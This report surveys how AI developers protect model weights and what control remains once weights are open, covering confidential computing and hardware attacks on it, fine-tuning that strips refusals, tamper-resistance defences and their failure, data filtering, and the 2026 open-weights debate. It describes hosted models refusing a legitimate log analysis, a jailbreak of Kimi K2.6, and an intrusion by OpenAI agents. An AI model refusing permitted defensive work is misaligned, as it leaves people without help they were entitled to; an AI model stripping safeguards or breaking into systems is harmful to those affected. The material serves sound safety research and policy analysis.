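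4. The developer checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. This check is called remote attestation.
5. If everything matches, the developer releases the key, and the virtual computer decrypts the weights.
6. The hardware encrypts the weights again whenever they travel between the main processor and the graphics processors, or from one graphics processor to another.

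Cloud companies already offer such machines. According to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Google Cloud's documentation describes one with Nvidia's H100 GPU.

The design assumes a thief who controls the cloud company's software but not the developer's. Attestation identifies the software on a machine but doesn't show that it is free of flaws. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the approved software can still read the weights, so the developer also needs egress limits and verification.

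The protection also covers only part of a large system. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that the protection doesn't extend to the ordinary network links between racks of processors, and that a single machine without it leaves a gap in it. The largest protected unit the paper lists is one rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system.

To measure how much the protection slows models down, Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran the same models with it on and off on a machine with eight B200 graphics processors. Chrapek and Copik (2025) had already tested the older H100 in *Confidential LLM Inference*.

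| Task | Hardware | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Four B200s | About 1.5% |
| Inference | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| Inference with unsuitable settings or software | B200 | 30% to 40% |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10% to 13% |
| Inference | H100 | 4% to 8% |

Much of the avoidable slowdown comes from sending the graphics processor many small instructions, each of which has to cross an encrypted channel. This added about 12 microseconds per instruction. In an artificial test with about 181 instructions per step, each step took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. Bundling the instructions reduced the slowdown to 4%. These figures don't include the time needed to start a protected machine or carry out attestation.

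For most developers, a loss of a few percent during inference is minor. Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection works, which is the more serious doubt.

### Attacks by people who can open the machine

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat this protection using a device built for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The device observes the data passing between the server's main processor and its memory. The data are encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data can produce the same encrypted pattern again. The researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys.

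On a fully updated Intel machine, researchers obtained a key that let them forge attestation reports and make an unprotected machine look protected. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running work without protection. A developer who trusted such a report would hand over the key to its weights. According to The Hacker News (2025), the findings came weeks after two other attacks on similar hardware.

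Intel and AMD, whose processors the researchers attacked, both say their products aren't meant to stop physical attacks. Intel has indicated that an update can't fix the encryption in its current processors. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, or releasing secrets only to individual processors known to be in secure places.

Those precautions suit rented servers. A developer has to trust the cloud company's guards and technicians, but the company's other administrators and most of its software still can't read the weights. This helps protect the weights from a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator who never enters the building.

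**Customers' premises.** A bank might want to run a closed model in its own building so that its records never leave. The developer could require attestation before releasing the weights, and the approved software could stop working when the contract ends. But checking the machine's location doesn't help, because the customer owns the building and can open the machine. An egress limit doesn't help either, because the weights have already left the developer. Confidential computing can deter a customer who has something to lose, but the developer should not count on it against one willing to attack the hardware. A contract and regular inspections may add more protection than another layer of encryption.

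A developer that puts a model on phones gives every owner a copy. Phones have protected areas for small secrets such as payment keys, but a language model usually runs on the main processors, with its weights in ordinary memory. An app can encrypt the stored weights, but it needs the key whenever it runs the model, so a skilled owner who takes control of the phone can probably recover the key and the weights. One successful owner can then publish the weights. The safest course is for the developer to put on phones only models whose leak it could accept, and to send harder requests to a hosted model.

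### Scrambling the weights in memory

Sources disagree about whether Nvidia's confidential computing encrypts weights inside the graphics processor's own memory. Jain and colleagues, drawing on a detailed study of Nvidia's design, state that the hardware controls who may read this memory but leaves its contents unencrypted. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights are encrypted there, but their account is less convincing because they took the security as given. If Jain and colleagues are right, a thief who gets past the access controls could copy readable weights.

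Jain and colleagues' defence, CloakLM, makes such a copy harder to use. Standard software loads a model's layers in order and puts each one in a continuous stretch of memory, so an outsider who copies the memory can work out where each layer begins and ends. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters them across the memory in small blocks, and can rearrange the blocks from time to time. The model's software keeps track of the blocks and runs normally. CloakLM also fills the connection to the graphics processor with harmless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data through it.

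CloakLM is designed to stop a thief elsewhere in the same data centre, such as someone using a neighbouring machine or a device attached to the hardware. Unlike confidential computing, it relies on the main computer and its operating system being trustworthy. Anyone who controls that computer can look up where the blocks are, so CloakLM does not protect against a dishonest cloud administrator with that access.

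In one test, the researchers copied a graphics processor's memory and tried different orderings of its contents until the model gave a known correct answer. They rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours with standard software, but could not rebuild 64 megabytes in the same time with CloakLM. In the other test, they simulated a device that records traffic to the graphics processor. Shuffling the layers cut the accuracy of a small stolen image classifier from about 90% to 50%, which is no better than guessing between two answers.

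CloakLM did not measurably slow the models' answers. It added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte, or 35.5 seconds for a model with 30 billion weights. Each rearrangement took about 1.5 seconds per graphics processor.

However, the scattered memory still contains every weight. The tests used existing attacks that depend on an orderly layout, and a thief who expected CloakLM might find statistical clues to which blocks belong together. Jain and colleagues accept that determined attackers may eventually get around it. They aim to make rebuilding a stolen model as expensive as training a new one, but the two tests don't show that it would be.

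### Marking weights to trace a stolen copy

A forensic watermark helps the owner recognize stolen weights and find out where they came from. Unlike the text watermarks used against distillation, it is in the weights themselves, so the owner needs access to the suspected weights to look for it.

Brown and colleagues tested a mark with 128 bits of information, enough to record the time and the data centre or server. They added redundant bits so that anyone reading the mark could correct some errors. They then spread the code over randomly chosen weights in one layer, changing each one very slightly. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one Nvidia A100.

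The researchers could still recover the mark's full message without errors after ordinary fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens. This suggests that a thief who only adapts the model to a new task would leave the mark in place.

The watermark test did not include deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Its fine-tuning was also much milder than what the paper's hypothetical thief would do. That thief compresses the weights to about one bit each and then repairs the model by training it on up to a billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as the test used. The watermark may not survive this because it consists of small details, which heavy compression discards.

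Watermarks could be most useful when a developer shares weights with several partners. If Meta had put a different mark in each researcher's copy of LLaMA, it might have been able to tell whose copy appeared online. However, two recipients could compare their copies, find the weights that differ, and try to disguise the source.

The method works only if the owner can eventually inspect the stolen copy, for instance because someone publishes it or the police seize a server. It is easy enough to add as a precaution, but it doesn't help against a government that keeps stolen weights on its own secret network.

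## What control remains once weights are public?

Encryption and egress limits protect weights that a developer wants to keep private. Once weights are public, through a release or a leak, the only safeguards that apply to every user are those built into the weights, such as trained refusals and gaps in the model's knowledge. Anyone with a copy of the weights can try to undo these safeguards.

The developer can no longer choose who uses the model or withdraw the copies people already have. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that access rules cannot apply to public weights, which are by definition broadly accessible.

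The developer also can no longer enforce limits on use, because requests don't pass through its machines. It can publish a safety classifier with the weights, and a careful business may run it, but a malicious user will leave it out.

The developer also can't stop anyone from altering the model, though it may be able to make some alterations more difficult. Most research on protecting open weights is about increasing that difficulty.

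### Why trained refusals are easy to remove

Training a model to refuse certain requests mainly changes which answers it tends to give, and the knowledge behind a refused answer usually stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that found fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities. Removing a refusal therefore doesn't require teaching the model anything difficult.

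Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic measurements in *TamperBench*, trying nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights. Some kinds used harmless training data to imitate a business that accidentally weakens a model's safeguards. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test.

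For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 within that limit. Ordinary models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, with little loss of ability. More safety training did not reliably help. In the Qwen3 family, the post-trained versions resisted tampering slightly better than the base versions. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained versions were slightly more harmful after tampering, apparently because they wrote better answers.

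In a preliminary test on larger models, 64 training examples were enough to bring Llama-3-70B to a score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion-weight version, so greater size gave no protection. The researchers tried up to 40 settings for each attack, so an attacker may need several attempts, but each is short.

The limit on lost ability matters because a model can comply with every request and still be useless. When the researchers chose settings for harmfulness alone, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. A skilled attacker can avoid that damage. OpenAI removed the refusals from its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, with a short extra stage of reinforcement learning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model then refused close to 0%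 of unsafe requests and scored as well as before on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Most users don't need to remove an open model's refusals themselves, because they can download a version from someone who already has. Wallace and colleagues note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

### Training against simulated tampering

If fine-tuning removes safeguards, a developer might prepare the model for fine-tuning before releasing it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method for this called TAR, short for "tampering attack resistance". It works as follows:

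1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, for example by training it to forget a dangerous subject.
2. A simulated attacker fine-tunes the model for 64 steps to bring the subject back. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples.)
3. The developer measures how far the attack succeeded.
4. The developer adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, while keeping the model's behaviour on other subjects close to what it was.
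5. The developer repeats this hundreds of times with different simulated attacks.

In symbols, the training looks for weights *θ* that minimize

*λ*₁ × average of *L*_TR(attack(*θ*)) + *λ*₂ × *L*_retain(*θ*).

The first term is low when the model still lacks the dangerous knowledge after an attack. The second is low when the model keeps its other abilities. The two *λ* values set the balance between the terms.

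The choice of *L*_TR was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's prediction errors large, the errors jumped during the first few steps of an attack and then fell again, so an attacker who kept training still succeeded. Rewarding entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens, worked better, and the simulated attacker failed throughout its 64 steps.

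The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge. Random guessing would score 25%. RMU is an earlier method of making a model forget. The scores after tampering are averages over up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before and after tampering | TAR, before and after tampering | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
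|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

RMU's protection almost disappeared under attack, while TAR's mostly held. However, TAR reduced general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. Tamirisa and colleagues also acknowledged that some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated attacks defeated TAR's protection.

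Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) soon found that the protection was weaker than these averages suggest. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, they retested TAR and a similar defence, RepNoise, using the original teams' published models and code. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the test five times, changing only the random order of the examples. At two of the settings, the worst of the five runs left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one. Random variation between runs could defeat TAR as well. Other small changes, such as different wording around the test questions, also made the defences look much weaker.

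An average over attacks is misleading here because an attacker can keep the best result. If an attack works in one run out of five, someone who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers claim only what they have tested, and compare this to the ratings for household safes. One such rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

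Later tests by Hossain and colleagues also found poor results for this family of defences. The published TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the model without TAR. Eight points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format. TAR lowered the harmfulness score after the worst attack by 0.12. When the researchers applied TAR themselves to three models, it helped slightly on one and not at all on the other two. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing, and the models still became harmful under attack.

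These defences can help against weaker tampering. In one test, Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful. A defence called Booster, with carefully chosen settings, cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, though only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. That could protect a company whose training data accidentally contain a few bad examples, but it would not stop someone trying to remove the safeguards, since every version of the defence failed against the full-strength attack.

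*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, reports that developers of these defences often say they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that the best last only several hundred when other teams attack them. An attacker who can run several hundred steps can usually run several thousand, so a defence that lasts only several hundred would usually not stop them.

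### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether removing dangerous material from the pre-training data, so that a model never learns it, would produce a safeguard that fine-tuning could not quickly undo. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text and the others on versions without documents about biological threats.

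The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list that another model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers. It kept documents with fewer than two of these terms, which made up more than 90% of the total. A small classifier then read the rest and decided which to remove. Because it read so few documents, the classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training itself. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about one in twelve. This must have discarded much harmless biology, but the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge.

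The researchers measured what the models knew using the biology questions in WMDP, which are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so a model could do well without knowing any biology. They therefore set aside the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

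The filtered models scored about as low as models with the best safeguards added after training. On the second version of the test, the filtered models scored at the level of guessing. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing subject with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models resisted this over ten times better than models with safeguards added later. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful material.

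In absolute terms, the attack was still small. It used 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost roughly $140, assuming a rent of $4 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that running it for longer would cost little more. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time, and note that WMDP's questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce. Truly dangerous material would presumably take even more expertise. But nobody yet knows how much of it an attacker would need, so it is hard to put a dollar figure on the protection.

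A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the summaries, but no defence withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

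This weakness matters because many AI systems can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage could also read it, so the model adds little. Their argument holds for their test, in which an untrained person could easily answer from the summary. It is less convincing for a task that requires combining many technical papers, where a capable model might help a novice a great deal.

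Filtering also appears to work for some dangers and not for others. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to trick into harmful behaviour than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for removing precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but does little about general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. They also added false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to confuse an attacker's model. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' test scores.

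All of this evidence comes from small models that could not compete with other open models of their size. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most leading developers already use basic data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that the developers who mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they had removed or how well it had worked, so outsiders can't tell whether the method works in large models.

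Newer studies support and extend this idea. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested data filtering on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins without reducing their performance on other proteins. The effect grew as model size increased from 35 million to three billion weights. This is encouraging because developers usually publish the weights of such models, and trained refusals are of little use in a model that doesn't hold conversations. The study still describes safeguarding open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

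Another approach combines filtering with active suppression. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that pushed the model away from predicting medical text. An attacker would then need over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to bring a model with one billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one. That is a large gain if good training material is the attacker's main obstacle. Stronger suppression also made the model worse at predicting the text it was supposed to learn, although this trade-off improved in larger models. Medicine was a convenient test subject, and a real developer would have to suppress something much narrower to keep the model useful to doctors.

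Drawing that line is difficult for any kind of filter. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have not established which training material leads to which abilities. Harmful passages also appear in otherwise useful documents, so removing whole documents discards good text. Users may also not need to alter the weights. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources, so tests that consider only fine-tuning are incomplete.

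### Testing the worst case before release

Attackers will modify an open model, so a developer that tests only the version it plans to publish will underestimate the danger. The developer can instead make the most dangerous version it can, test what that version can do, and use the results to decide whether to publish. OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the decision to release the models. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

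Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and then trained two specialised versions with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning tools. They trained the biology version to use a web browser and included specialist data in its training material. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

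They compared the results with those of OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had rated below High, and those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Little or no gain |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one internal test, worse on the other three; similar on average in tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | Worse on every test where the models' scores differed |
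| Compared with other open models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |

In biology, the modified model beat the human-expert baseline on written questions about biological threats. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it for this. In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused the test tasks, so removing refusals did not help. No model could break into the simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional-level puzzles would take 367 attempts at each. A well-funded attacker might accept that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

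OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either field, even after this training. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, and it published the weights.

The study is more informative than a test of refusals, but its comparisons are uneven. OpenAI fine-tuned its own model and left the other open models as they were, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it probably is. The researchers also say they may have missed the worst case because their training data were limited, their software tools were simple, and they did not try teaching the model the material that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker may find a better method than the developer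 did, so any test of this kind can show only that a model is at least as dangerous as the test found. The model can also become more dangerous after release as people build better tools for it, and by then the developer can't withdraw the weights.

OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. Reducing the text on a subject is evidently much less effective than removing it, as O'Brien and colleagues tried to do.

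OpenAI also designed the tests, ran most of them and made the decision. It did not publish the modified versions, for good reason, so outsiders can't examine them. But outsiders can check the conclusion by fine-tuning the public weights themselves, which is impossible with a hosted model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published a month before gpt-oss, found no sign in public documents that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing models with their safeguards removed. Meta, for example, generally gave no figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models. OpenAI's study was a clear improvement on that practice.

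A developer that repeats the exercise with a stronger model may get a less reassuring result. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace. They also warned that a series of releases could reach that level through small increases in capability. A developer therefore has to assess how dangerous its model is in itself, as well as how much danger it adds.

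### What is left outside the weights

Developers and other companies can still influence what happens to an open model through contracts, websites and computing services. These measures work best on people who can be identified and have something to lose.

A licence can forbid certain uses and give the developer grounds to sue. That matters to an established company with customers, money and a reputation, but means little to an anonymous user on a private machine, because the developer won't know about the breach or whom to sue. Researchers who requested LLaMA in 2023 had to accept a non-commercial licence, but the weights still leaked.

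**Gated downloads.** Meta's application process for LLaMA delayed the spread of the weights by only about a week. Gates may be more useful for the material an attacker would need to restore knowledge a model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues published their models trained on filtered data but withheld the documents they had removed, and people have to register to obtain WMDP's biology texts. These files can leak too, but far fewer people have a reason to pass them on.

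**Removal by hosting sites.** After a hosting site deletes a model, anyone who still has a copy can share it again. The forum post *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* reports that the leaked LLaMA weights spread as a torrent. People who download a torrent can also send pieces of the file to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. The post compares the problem to pirated films and software, which remain widely available despite decades of laws against piracy.

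Hosting sites also have trouble recognizing a banned model. They can block exact copies by comparing digital fingerprints, but changing even one number in the weights changes the fingerprint, so a fine-tuned or compressed copy won't match. To catch altered copies, a site would have to compare the weights themselves, and users could still move to a site that doesn't check.

A staged release, like that of GPT-2, gives the developer time to look for misuse before it publishes the most capable version. But offering a new model through an API first shows only how people misuse the original model, not what they could do after fine-tuning it, so the developer also needs a worst-case test like OpenAI's.

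A cloud company that runs an open model behind its own API can check customers, filter requests and close accounts. The model's developer has no say in how it uses these controls unless the two have an agreement. A customer who dislikes the rules can run the same weights at another company.

Controlling customers who rent bare processors is harder. The cloud company knows who pays, but not necessarily which model is running or why. An attack like the one in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, which ran two processors for 17 hours, would look like ordinary work. Confidential computing makes checking harder still because it hides the contents of the rented machine's memory from the cloud company. Limits on cloud use could have the most effect on the largest models, because these need a dozen expensive processors, but they can't stop someone from running a small model on their own computer.

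## What is gained and what is lost by keeping weights closed?

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer has to assess the benefits and dangers before publishing them. Both depend on how much difference the open weights make, which is easy to exaggerate. A model may provide dangerous information that is also available in any library, and people may credit an open model with work that a hosted one would have done equally well.

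### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a framework for making this comparison when the concern is misuse. An open model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond existing technology, such as web search, or beyond closed models. Suppose criminals exploit 100 software flaws a year and would exploit 130 if a certain model were public. Releasing the model would add 30 exploited flaws, or only 10 if defenders used it to fix 20 of those 30 in time.

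The framework has six steps. This is how they apply to attackers who use a model to find flaws in software:

1. The analyst names the attackers, their resources and their method, since a lone hacker and a state would use a model differently. Writing malicious software is a separate threat that needs its own analysis, though researchers often lump the two together.
2. The analyst estimates the risk without open models. Attackers have long used fuzzers, which feed a program unusual input until something breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. This step needs a count of the flaws that attackers already find and exploit, but they keep many of them secret.
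3. The analyst describes the existing defences. Organizations protect their systems in layers, scan their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws. The evidence needed is how quickly they install fixes, including the slowest, whom an average would hide.
4. The analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. Ideally, this would compare attackers who have an open model with similar attackers who have only older tools or a hosted model. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models for this purpose.
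5. The analyst asks how easily defenders could respond. They can use models too, and one study found that language models extended the reach of a popular fuzzer. It is harder to find out how many organizations would do this in time.
6. The analyst states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers, and would invest in using them. They also assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

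They concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. They judged the marginal risk considerable for another misuse, making sexual images of people without their consent. Photo-editing software had long made this possible, but open image models made it much easier for people without editing skills. Users could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone or laptop, where no provider could stop them.

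Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left at least one step incomplete. Those studies had therefore not established how much open models added to the dangers, though this doesn't show that the dangers were small.

Models have improved greatly since then. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reported in *Open-weight models* that Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before the fixes reached users. It put the cost at roughly $1,000 per exploit. This is far stronger evidence of capability than anyone had in 2024, but it concerns a different threat, because a published fix helps show where the flaw is. To estimate the marginal risk, an analyst would also need to know what the same exploits would cost without the model and whether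 criminals are making them.

Direct evidence that open models are being misused is hard to collect because people can run them without being monitored. Kembery and colleagues point out that publishing a model can leave decision-makers knowing less about who uses it and how. A lack of reported misuse is therefore less reassuring for an open model than for a hosted one, whose provider can search its logs.

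The result also depends on the baseline. GLM-5.3 may add a lot of risk compared with a world without capable open models, but much less if its predecessor, GLM-5.2, is already public. If every developer measures only the risk added since the last open model, each increase can look small while the total grows. Analysts should therefore also report the total risk.

Even a complete analysis would not settle whether to publish a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

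### The case for open weights

Some research requires the weights themselves, including studies of how a model works internally and how well its safeguards withstand tampering. Experiments on hosted models are also harder to repeat, because providers regularly retire old versions. Safety filters hinder other research. Kapoor and colleagues mention a study that simulated people's behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. Even with open weights, however, researchers can't find out where a model's biases come from without the training data, which developers seldom publish.

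People who run a model themselves can adapt it without showing a provider their data. A bank or hospital can fine-tune it on confidential records, and speakers of a language the developer neglected can improve the model for their own use. Those who run the model can also choose how it should behave, whereas with a closed model, one company decides for everyone what behaviour is acceptable.

Open models can also be much cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares pairs of models on the price of cybersecurity tasks that both solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open, cost $0.28. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices. Such differences might put pressure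 on closed providers to charge less.

Finally, no provider can take away a copy that someone already has. When the US export-control order of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for everyone, its customers lost the model whatever they used it for. An open-weight model would have kept running, though a government can still make using it illegal. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers of open models over alleged theft of American technology. Such sanctions might force law-abiding companies to stop using a model that still worked.

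Hugging Face saw several of these benefits when it investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. It needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruders had done. It first sent the material to leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The attackers' data, including the credentials it referred to, never left the company.

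A trusted-access programme might have prevented the refusals, but only if Hugging Face had obtained approval before the attack. The log would still have gone to an outside company. The case is good evidence that defenders should have a capable open model ready, though a small firm without suitable servers or staff would have found it harder to run such a model. It is weaker evidence against restricting hosted models, and Hugging Face itself says it is not an argument against those models' safeguards.

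### The July 2026 letter

Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, during a dispute over whether the United States should restrict open models. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just come close to the performance of leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Its success prompted a 24 July industry letter to policymakers, available as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

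About two dozen companies and groups signed at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM. PPC Land counted 77 organizations three days later, and Microsoft reported more than 270 by September. Google and OpenAI joined during the first weekend. Both keep their strongest models closed, and signing did not commit them to publishing anything.

The letter argues that open weights let organizations build on advanced models without training their own, choose a cheaper model for simple tasks, and avoid dependence on one provider. It also argues that open weights help safety, because defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI that attackers already use, and because a large community of outsiders can find and repair weaknesses that a single company might miss. The signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They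 ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

The arguments about cost and independence are stronger than the one about safety, which relies on a comparison with open-source software. Programmers can usually find and correct the lines that cause a fault in open-source code, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Outsiders can still discover that a model behaves badly and train a better version, but this doesn't change the copies that attackers already have.

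Many of the signatories also have a commercial interest. Nvidia sells the processors that run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers. AsiaOne notes that Microsoft's chief executive had publicly argued that open models would help customers control their costs. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but the letter contains no measurements to support them.

### The case for closed weights

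The strongest argument for keeping weights closed is that the developer can notice misuse and respond. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned the accounts, reported them and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could do this partly because it runs the model itself. If the same people had used an open model on their own computers, its developer could not have seen their conversations or cut off their access.

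The disclosure shows that monitoring can catch dangerous use, but it doesn't show how much monitoring misses or how far the banned users would have got with or without Claude.

CBS News contrasts this with a test of Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6. Mindgard, a company that sells security for AI systems, spent a week bypassing the model's restrictions. It reported that the model then produced material on terrorism, cyberattacks and biological weapons. This is weak evidence of marginal risk, because the material may be inaccurate. The case is stronger evidence that releasing weights limits how a developer can respond to a warning. Mindgard alerted Moonshot and had received no reply by the time of the CBS report. If Moonshot had kept the weights closed, it could have acted on the warning by correcting or withdrawing the model, but it could no longer do either to copies that people had downloaded.

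Open models may also weaken the safeguards of closed ones. Kembery and colleagues warn that attackers might use an older model without safeguards to jailbreak a newer hosted model, and so get help from a more capable system than any they could download.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. It was the only leading AI developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thought it pointless to forbid American businesses to use Chinese models, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

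Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses, strengthen competition. He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave biology as a likely counterexample. A sufficiently capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years at best. He proposed requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

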